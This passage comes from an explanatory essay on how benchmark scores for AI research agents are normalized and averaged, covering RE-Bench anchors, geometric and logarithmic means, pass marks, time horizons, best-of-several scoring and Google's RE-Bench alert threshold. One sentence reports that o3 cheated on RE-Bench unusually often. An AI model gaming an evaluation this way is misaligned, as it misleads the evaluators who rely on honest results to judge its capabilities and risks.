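A scores half a point lower than B on the Rust task, so it has the higher average only if it scores above 1.5 on running time. A 47-second script can't score that high on the linear scale, but it can on the other two.

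Changing an anchor can also reverse the agents' ranking. Suppose METR had a better Rust solution that solved 26% of the problems. Both agents' Rust scores would halve, and with running time on a linear scale, A would average 0.76 and B 0.75, putting A ahead even though neither agent's solutions had changed.

Reversals like these can happen only when each system beats the other on at least one task. If one system beats another on every task, it has the higher mean under any anchors and any of the three scales, as long as the evaluator doesn't cap the scores. Before drawing conclusions from a small lead, one can check whether the leader is ahead on most of the tasks.

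### The geometric mean of ratios

Computer designers had a similar problem in the 1980s. They timed several programs on each machine, divided each running time by a reference machine's time for the same program, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of such normalized results leads to wrong conclusions, and that designers should use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers.

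One of their examples, which James Smith took up in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), has three processors and two programs. The means weight the programs by their shares of the workload, 60% for the first and 40% for the second. Lower values are better in every row.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
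| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to X | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to Y | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to Z | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |

With the arithmetic mean of ratios, whichever processor serves as the reference comes out fastest. The geometric mean avoids this. For two programs with weights v and w, times x₁ and x₂, and reference times r₁ and r₂,

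(x₁ / r₁)ᵛ × (x₂ / r₂)ʷ = (x₁ᵛ × x₂ʷ) / (r₁ᵛ × r₂ʷ)

The denominator is the same for every processor, so changing the reference multiplies all the means by the same factor. Their order stays the same, and Y is fastest whichever processor is the reference.

Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". This mix of programs takes longest to run on Y, as the last row shows. In another of his examples, one computer needs 1 second and 1,000 seconds for two programs, and a second computer needs 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the first computer takes about nine times as long to finish both programs. Smith recommends adding up the times before normalizing the total. He says Fleming and Wallace gave the same advice for raw times.

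Smith's remedy of totaling raw scores before normalizing requires tasks that share a unit. In RE-Bench, the two running times share one, as do the two losses. But the kernel's 4.76 milliseconds would barely affect a total that included the script's 272 seconds unless the evaluator chose how many runs of each program to count. A win rate and a loss cannot be meaningfully added. An evaluator whose tasks have different units therefore has to normalize before averaging, the order Smith warned against.

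### Scores that can be 0 or negative

The geometric mean is unreliable for normalized scores because a score measured from a starting solution can be 0 or negative. Fleming and Wallace's argument for the geometric mean concerns ratios of times, which are always positive. One score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, however well the system did on the other tasks. Two scores of −0.5 would get a geometric mean of 0.5, because their product is 0.25. If one of two scores is negative and the other is positive, their product has no real square root.

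Even when all scores are positive, only part of the argument carries over. The geometric mean of the scores is the geometric mean of the distances xᵢ − bᵢ divided by the geometric mean of the gaps rᵢ − bᵢ. The reference appears only in the gaps, which are the same for every system, so it still can't affect the ranking. The starting solution can, because each system's distance is measured from it. On the speed-up scale, agent A has a geometric mean of √(2.53 × 0.50) = 1.12, ahead of B's 1.00. If the Rust starting solution had already solved 5% of the problems, A's Rust score would fall to 1.5 / 8 = 0.19 and its geometric mean to 0.69, putting it behind B, which would still have 1.00.

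The geometric mean also gives a lot of credit for tiny improvements. Going from one Rust problem solved to two doubles the Rust score from 0.044 to 0.088, which raises the geometric mean by the same factor as going from 0.5 to 1 on another task. An evaluator could add a constant to every score before multiplying, but then the result depends on the constant.

*MLS-Bench* deliberately uses the harsher geometric mean over a task's settings, so that a method can't make up for failure in one setting by doing very well in another. It uses arithmetic means to combine different tasks.

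### What a mean of logarithmic scores amounts to

Averaging METR's logarithmic scores brings a geometric mean back in, and without the trouble at 0. Write uᵢ = bᵢ / xᵢ for the system's speed-up on task i and Rᵢ = bᵢ / rᵢ for the expert's. The score is sᵢ = ln uᵢ / ln Rᵢ, and the mean over n tasks is

S = (1/n) Σ ln uᵢ / ln Rᵢ = ln Π uᵢ^(1 / (n ln Rᵢ))

Ranking systems by S is the same as ranking them by the product of their speed-ups, each raised to the power 1 / (n ln Rᵢ). An ordinary geometric mean would raise each speed-up to the power 1/n. A system that made no progress on a task has a speed-up of 1 there, which leaves the product unchanged. A script slower than the starting solution contributes a factor between 0 and 1, which lowers the product but doesn't make it zero.

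But the expert's speed-up is now in the exponent, where it no longer cancels, so the ranking depends on the reference. This hardly matters for RE-Bench's two running-time tasks, because the experts' speed-ups were 2.89 and 2.98, which give exponents of 0.47 and 0.46 in a mean of the two. The same formula covers the two loss tasks if one replaces running time with loss − 1.5. The experts' ratios on those tasks were 6.9 and 2.0, so the exponents differ by the factor of 2.8 found above.

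If one expert made a script 10% faster and another made a script 100 times as fast, a system that halved the starting time on both tasks would score 7.3 on the first and 0.15 on the second. An evaluator could avoid this imbalance by averaging the logarithms of the speed-ups without dividing by ln Rᵢ. This would rank systems by the geometric mean of their speed-ups, which doesn't depend on any expert, but a score of 1 would no longer mean that a system matched the expert.

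### One very large score

How much a single result can change an average depends on the kind of mean. In Smith's example, one program's speed stays at 1 million operations per second while another's rises from 1 million to 1,000 million. The arithmetic mean of the two speeds rises to 500.5 million and the geometric mean to 31.6 million, but the harmonic mean, which is the total number of operations divided by the total time, rises only to about 2 million.

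Two other summaries reduce the effect of extreme scores by ignoring their size. The median is the middle score in sorted order. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the earlier example, the system with 4 on the Rust task and 0.25 on six others has a mean of 0.79, but its median and interquartile mean are both 0.25, well below the steadier system's 0.75. With only two tasks, as in the example of agents A and B, the median equals the mean.

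Researchers who train agents on Atari games have the most experience with this problem, because a few of the games produce enormous scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games so easy for agents that they inflate the mean disproportionately. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) gives all three summaries for seven learning methods on 56 games, with three runs per game. Five of the methods are enough to show how the summaries disagree, and the last of the five is the paper's own.

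| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| RL-D² | 31.33 | 4.09 | 4.98 |

IMPALA-Macro has a higher mean than IMPALA but a lower interquartile mean. DQN's mean is twice PPO's, but their other two summaries are almost equal. For IMPALA-Macro, the middle half of the runs accounts for only about 7% of the total score and the top quarter for at least 88%, so its mean mostly reflects a few games on which it scores extremely well. RL-D² comes first on all three summaries.

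Atari researchers relied on the median until Agarwal and colleagues examined it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran five methods 100 times each on a benchmark that allows little training, then drew small samples of those runs to see how much a typical paper's figures would vary. They point out that the median of a few runs is biased as well as noisy, so its errors don't average out.

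For example, suppose a system always scores 0 on one task and 1 on a second, and scores either 0.6 or 1.4 on a third with equal chance. Its true averages are 0, 1 and 1, so the true median is 1. With one run per task, the median is 0.6 when the third score is low and 1 when it is high, so it averages 0.8 instead of 1. More runs reduce this error, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the number needed can be large. In one case they examined, a claim of improvement in the median was statistically defensible only with 25 runs, and in another only with 100, although many researchers considered 20 or 30 plenty.

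Later work also reports the interquartile mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few runs with unusually high scores make the mean overstate typical performance, and because the usual standard error assumes symmetric data without such extremes. The paper tests agents on modified versions of games. It averages the scores for each game's versions before combining games, so that a game with many versions doesn't count more than the others.

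The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the scores as well as the best, so failing completely on a fifth of the tasks may not lower a system's score. Atari researchers usually pool the runs from all games before they drop the extremes, which can remove whole tasks. *ANO* tests its method on six simulated robot tasks with five runs each. The top quarter of those 30 runs is 7.5 runs, so if all five runs on one task are the highest, that task drops out entirely. The choice of anchors also still affects the result, because a different reference can move a game's runs into or out of the middle half.

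### What current benchmarks do

Benchmarks of research agents published in 2025 and 2026 mostly stay with the arithmetic mean.

| Benchmark or paper | Tasks | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|
| *MLRC-Bench* | 7 | mean of uncapped scores |
| *AgentHPOBench* | 30 | mean of scores capped at −1 and 1 |
| *AI4AI-Bench* | 10 | mean of scores limited to the range 0 to 1 |
| *MLS-Bench* | 140 | mean over the tasks in each of 12 areas, then over the areas |
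| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, on data science competitions | 30 | mean percentile among human entrants, and share of runs that earn a medal |
| *ANO* | 40 games, 6 robot tasks | median and interquartile mean |

Averaging scores within each area and then across areas gives tasks unequal weights. In *MLS-Bench*, the trustworthy learning area has eight tasks and the language model area has 18, so a trustworthy-learning task counts 2.25 times as much as a language-model task in the overall score. For the final submissions of the five models that took the full benchmark, weighting all tasks equally does not change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 36.0 to 34.9 in the published averages and by 36.4 to 35.2 with equal weights.

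Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the mean percentile over the medal rate because a percentile reflects every improvement, covers the full range of results, and doesn't jump at a medal boundary. An agent that rises from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard competition may still win no medal. In their results after 24 hours, the two measures rank agents differently. The Gemini 3.1 version of their agent has a mean percentile of 81.5, against 72.7 for a rival called CobraAgent. But CobraAgent earns at least a bronze medal in 78.9% of runs, against 72.2% for theirs, though it wins gold in only 16.7%, against 41.1%.

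### Five or seven tasks

A mean over a handful of tasks can depend heavily on one of them. Removing task j, with score sⱼ, from a set of n tasks with mean S changes the mean by (S − sⱼ) / (n − 1). With seven tasks, the mean moves by a sixth of its distance from the dropped score. METR left the scaling-law task out of its DeepSeek averages. If a model had a mean of 0.4 over seven tasks and had scored 1 on that one, leaving it out would lower the mean to 0.3.

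This check can be done with the published results of Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues. They multiply scores by 100, so the competition's baseline scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100. All five models used the same agent software, and each score is the best of eight attempts. For five of the seven tasks, leaving out the task doesn't change the order of the models. The table shows the results of leaving out each of the other two, along with the median and the interquartile mean. A quarter of seven tasks is 1.75, so the interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest scores and gives the second-lowest and second-highest a quarter of the normal weight.

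| Model | All seven | Without machine unlearning | Without rainfall prediction | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-exp-1206 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 9.3 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | −5.2 | 9.7 | −8.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is best or tied for best on four of the seven tasks, but it has the lowest mean because it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning, where the aim is to make a model forget part of its training data without losing its other abilities. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues trace the failure to a solution that treated forgetting and preserving as separate goals. Without that task, Claude would be second, 0.2 points behind Gemini. Setting all negative scores to 0 would also put it second, with a mean of 9.0 against Gemini's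 9.5.

Whether Claude deserves last place depends on what the average is for. Someone who would use a model on all seven kinds of problem without checking its work should count the −94.7 in full. But someone who would compare each solution with the baseline and keep the better one loses nothing from the failure, and should set negative scores to 0.

Gemini stays first in every column, but its average depends heavily on one task. The benchmark's main finding is that the best agent closed, on average, 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Rainfall prediction, on which Gemini scored 43.1, accounts for two thirds of that figure, and without it the average is 3.7%.

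The seven tasks can also be treated as a sample of possible research problems. Gemini's lead over Llama averages 3.0 points per task, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across the tasks. The standard error is 4.5 / √7 = 1.7, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 7.2. Gemini's lead over Claude averages 14.5 points, with an interval from about −24 to 53. These intervals are rough because the method assumes that the differences include no extreme values. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about a dozen tasks to distinguish Gemini from Llama and more than 30 to distinguish Gemini from Claude.

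Repeated runs can't replace additional tasks. The Atari comparison of IMPALA and IMPALA-Macro has 95% intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs within each game and records how much the summary varies. Because the games stay fixed, the intervals describe what would happen if somebody trained the agents again on the same 56 games, not how the methods would do on other games. The two methods' intervals don't overlap on either the mean or the interquartile mean, so further runs would probably confirm both results, even though the two summaries rank the methods in opposite orders.

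New tasks also help less when they resemble the old ones. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues point out that six of RE-Bench's seven tasks concern language modelling, so a system that is good at that kind of work scores higher on nearly all of them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against reading much into o3's weak RE-Bench result because it covered only five tasks, while METR's broader suite had almost 200.

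The pass-or-fail results have the same weakness. In Stanford AIMS Lab's database of METR's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an average success rate of 0.452 on RE-Bench and Grok 4 has 0.442. If both averages cover all seven tasks, Grok 4 would match Claude Sonnet 4.5 by raising its success rate on one task by 0.08.

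## What a score says about human-level ability

An average score of 1 means that the system did as well, on average, as one person's solution to each task, however many tasks there are. On RE-Bench, a system that scores 0.8 did better than METR's average recruited expert did in a working day, but worse than the author of the reference solution, who had much longer. Some experts scored above 1, so it isn't the human maximum.

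A score of 0.5 has even less connection to human effort. The LLM Foundry script scores 0.5 when it runs in 160 seconds, and an expert might reach that in twenty minutes with one well-known change or need most of a day. Based on METR's figures, the lower part of the scale seems to take people much less time than the upper part. If people worked three to five eight-hour days on the reference solutions, they took 24 to 40 hours to reach 1. The recruited experts covered the first 0.64 in eight hours, so the remaining 0.36 would have taken 16 to 32 hours, at a quarter to a seventh of the earlier pace. This estimate is rough because it compares different people.

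To relate scores to human effort, an evaluator needs more data. They can time people on the task or decide which result counts as having done a person's work.

### Human hours

In a test much like the LLM Foundry task, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

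With the starting code at 0 and the researcher's result at 1, the three scales from the earlier comparison give these scores:

| | Linear | Logarithmic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 3x | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Skilled researcher, 4x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 52x | 1.31 | 2.85 | 17 |
| Human hours for 52x at a constant pace | 5–10 | 11–23 | 68–136 |

The last row multiplies Mythos Preview's score by four to eight hours. This assumes that a person's score rises by the same amount every hour. A single timing isn't enough to tell whether that is true on any scale, or on which one.

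Human progress can't be steady on the linear scale, because a researcher who removes three quarters of the running time in four to eight hours would, at the same pace, reach a running time of zero after another third of that time. A second stretch of four to eight hours would take the researcher from 4x to 16x if progress is steady on the logarithmic scale, but only to 7x if it is steady on the speed-up scale. Anthropic gives no second timing, so the hours aren't evidence for either 2.85 or 17 as a multiple of human work.

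The RE-Bench figures suggest that people's progress slows over time, even though METR scores most of the tasks on a logarithmic scale. If people also slow down on Anthropic's test, 11 to 23 hours is too low an estimate for reaching 52x. The true figure could be near 100 hours, or a typical researcher might never find the necessary changes.

Comparing the finished code is safer because the result doesn't depend on the starting code. Mythos Preview's version runs 13 times as fast as the one a skilled researcher produces in four to eight hours. If Anthropic had supplied starting code that was already twice as fast, and everyone had still ended with the same final versions, the speed-ups would have been 1.5x for Opus 4, 2x for the researcher and 26x for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score would have risen from 2.85 to 4.70 on the logarithmic scale and from 17 to 25 on the speed-up scale, but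 its code would still have been 13 times as fast as the researcher's. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends comparing the models with each other and with the human instead.

How much a person gets done in an hour also depends on how well they know the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in METR's software as the people who maintain it. A researcher who knew Anthropic's training code well might therefore reach 4x in an hour, while a competent researcher new to the code might need a week.

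Anthropic also describes a research project in which humans were scored on the scale instead of setting one end of it. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 was the weak supervisor's own performance, and a score of 1 was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 0.23 in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing.

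If the human result were set to 1, the agents would score 4.2, but that score wouldn't show how much time the work took. According to the published figures, the agents used about ten times as many hours, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. Nobody knows what two people would have achieved in ten weeks. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

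### Pass marks

METR connects scores with human time in another way. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length means the time skilled people need. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks for this: 97 from HCAST, the seven from RE-Bench and 66 tiny ones that take a person seconds. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted the curve

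p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t = h, the bracket is 0 and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon still completes some four-hour tasks, so Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is loose in describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete.

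The curve needs successes and failures, but RE-Bench gives scores. On most HCAST tasks, people work towards a fixed target and METR records how long the successful ones take. On RE-Bench, METR told people to get the best result they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set its pass mark at the mean score of the people who had spent between seven and nine hours on it.

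A system that passes has scored at least as well as the average expert does in a working day, a threshold usually below the reference solution's score. If the experts' scores are symmetric around their mean, about half the experts fail. A model that passes such a task 50% of the time is about as good as the experts, and one that passes nearly 100% of the time almost always matches or beats their average.

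The choice of scale matters less after this conversion than it does for an average. Once the pass mark is a running time, whether a script beats it is the same in seconds or in logarithms. But the scale does affect where the mark falls. Suppose three experts start with the LLM Foundry script, which takes 272 seconds, and get it to 94, 136 and 272 seconds, the last making no improvement. Their mean score corresponds to a running time of 167 seconds on the linear scale, 152 on the logarithmic scale and 138 on the speed-up scale. A system whose script takes 160 seconds passes on the linear scale and fails on the other two.

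A pass mark also limits the effect of extreme results. An infinite score counts as only one pass, and so does an invalid result that goes undetected.

Converting scores to pass or fail discards the differences between results on the same side of the mark. With a pass mark of 0.64, systems that score 0.1 and 0.63 both fail, and systems that score 0.65 and 3 both pass. Kwa and colleagues note that the conversion usually turned partial progress on RE-Bench into 0, since the models of early 2025 were below the human level there. When they used continuous scores instead, the most recent models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still lay above the long-run trend in time horizons. The conversion therefore didn't create that gap, although they say it is hard to distinguish from noise.

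Reducing scores to pass or fail now loses more information about the strongest models than about the weakest. In Stanford AIMS Lab's database of METR's run logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a RE-Bench pass rate of 0.034, GPT-5 has 0.382, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 0.974. The last figure (0.9744 in the database) matches 38 passes in 39 runs. If that is the count and the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 87% to more than 99%. A better model could hardly improve on this, and two models that both pass every time could have average scores of 1 and 3. The pass rate can't show whether Opus 4.6 usually beats the experts' average narrowly or by a wide margin.

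### Two readings of o3

OpenAI's o3 shows how far an average score and a time horizon can diverge. In METR's April 2025 evaluation, o3 had a lower average score than other models on five RE-Bench tasks. However, its time horizon was about an hour and a half, which was above the long-term trend and longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of just under an hour. Readers asked whether progress had stalled or sped up.

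The mix of tasks is part of the explanation. RE-Bench supplies only seven of the 170 tasks behind the horizon, and o3 completed some other tasks of more than an hour, including a few of more than four hours, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no success. The pass mark explains some of the rest. A model that narrowly misses it on an eight-hour task gets the same 0 as one that falls far short, so a low partial score on RE-Bench lowers o3's horizon estimate no more than a near miss would.

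Mean score and pass rate can rank models differently, even on the same tasks. Suppose model P scores 0.5 in every run, while model Q scores 1 in one run out of five and 0.1 in the others. P has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.28, but with a pass mark of 0.64, P never passes and Q passes 20% of the time. Something similar may have happened with o3, whose pass rate in the Stanford database is 0.193, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.034. But o3 cheated on RE-Bench unusually often, and both of its results depend on how METR dealt with those runs.

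The curve also gives a way to check whether eight hours is a good rating for the RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%, which implies β ≈ 1. For that value, the formula simplifies to

p ≈ h / (h + t)

The table sets t to eight hours and assumes the same β for all three models. For Opus 4.6, it uses the 12-hour horizon that Anthropic cites from METR.

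| Model | Time horizon | Predicted pass rate | RE-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 11% | 3% |
| o3 | about 1.5 hours | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 60% | 97% |

The predictions are approximate, because METR changed its task collection between the first and last rows. Still, RE-Bench seems to have been harder than its rating for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much easier than its rating for Opus 4.6, possibly because most of the tasks let a solver measure each change at once and try again, which current models can do without tiring. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this kind of optimization within a clearly defined experiment, but says it still lags behind people in choosing goals. Reaching the eight-hour pass mark on RE-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model can do other research work that takes a person eight hours.

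### The best of several attempts

A score also depends on how many attempts an evaluator allows. People in METR's comparison group each had one long attempt at a task, while AI systems often get many attempts and the evaluator keeps the best.

The case for scoring a model by its best attempt is strongest when a user could also try several times and keep the best result. When the American and British government AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, they counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded, provided a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and 35% of its individual attempts succeeded. The best comparison model scored 35% and 30% on the same measures, so counting the best of ten doubled o1's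 lead from 5 points to 10. The institutes note that they spent far less on each task than a person's work would have cost, so their results may understate what a model could do with a comparable budget.

On a continuous scale, keeping only the best attempt favors systems whose scores vary more. If a system's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 attempts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A steady system with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore gets about 0.78, while an erratic one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets about 0.93. That ranking is right for a user who can run everything 16 times and keep the best result, but a user with time for only one attempt would prefer the steady system.

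The same correction would raise the human figure. Four experts with eight hours each use 32 hours in total, the same as a system making 16 two-hour attempts. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 around their mean of 0.64, the best of four would average about 1.05. A system whose best of 16 attempts scores 1.05 would then match the best of four experts, although it appears far ahead of the average expert.

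Pass rates are just as sensitive to the number of attempts, but the size of the effect depends on how the passes are spread across tasks, which the published average doesn't show. If o3 had a 19.3% chance of passing every RE-Bench task, it would pass a given task at least once in 16 independent runs 97% of the time. But the same average could come from a model that always passes one task, passes a second about a third of the time and never passes the other five. That model would pass at most two of the seven tasks, or 29%, however many attempts it had.

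### Google's alert threshold

Google uses the best of several attempts on RE-Bench to help decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it ran the five tasks that don't need internet access 24 times each, with a two-hour limit per run. It then drew random samples of 16 runs from the 24, each sample representing an agent with a 32-hour budget. It kept the highest score in each sample and calculated a confidence interval from the spread of these maxima.

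The scaling-law task is an exception. The agent never sees its score on this task and so can't know which attempt to submit, so Google takes the mean over all runs. Averaging limits the effect of lucky guesses while keeping the task, which METR dropped for the DeepSeek models.

The confidence intervals depend on very few runs. If Google drew the samples with replacement, as is usual with this method, the best of the 24 runs appears in 49% of the samples, and at least one of the best two appears in 75%. The upper end of a 95% interval is then always the best run, and the lower end is the fifth best. The interval can't extend above the best observed score, even though 24 new runs could easily produce a higher one.

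Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and roughly twice as high on the LLM Foundry and scaling-law tasks. Doubling two of five scores from 0.5 to 1 raises the average by 0.2. Google concluded that the aggregate was "substantially below the alert threshold".

That threshold is an early warning for what Google calls critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for automating machine learning research when it can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. It reaches a companion level for acceleration when its use has substantially sped up AI progress.

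Although Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" the threshold, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) puts its average at 1.04, slightly above the expert reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its slower Deep Think mode, averaged 1.27 and was still below the threshold. If Google calculated both averages in the same way, the threshold must be higher than 1.27. Google doesn't give the threshold's value in either document.

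The card also shows that a score is hard to interpret without its scale. In it, Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored double the human-normalized baseline on the LLM Foundry task by cutting the running time from 300 seconds to 47, against a reference of 94. Those times give a normalized score of 1.23 on the linear scale, 1.60 on the logarithmic scale and 2.46 on the speed-up scale. None of these is 2, but the reference time is exactly twice the model's time, so Google may have reported that ratio as the score. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had published only a quick summary of these safety tests.

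Google argues that because RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that performs poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI development much. This reasoning is sound for a low average but supports few conclusions about a high one. A model can beat every reference solution and still be unable to choose a research direction, coordinate a project or notice that a result is wrong. Once the average passes 1, setting the threshold means deciding how much better than an expert a model must be on five short tasks before it might replace a whole team, and the scores alone can't determine that.

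An average above 1 also doesn't show how broad the ability is. A model could average 1.27 by scoring 1.27 on all five tasks, or by scoring 1 on four of them and 2.35 on the LLM Foundry task, where 2.35 requires a script that runs in 22 seconds. Four of Google's five tasks have no maximum score, so one very large result alone could trigger the alert. Reporting the share of tasks on which a model beats the reference, along with the average, would distinguish these cases. Neither figure includes the cost of the runs, although comparable cost is part of Google's definition of full automation.

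The threshold also has to allow for progress between tests. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models built before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. Google's average rose from 1.04 to 1.27 between reports published three months apart, though part of the gain may come from Deep Think mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) relied on the Gemini 3.1 Pro assessment instead of giving a new RE-Bench result, on the grounds that the newer model had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas that the safety framework covers.
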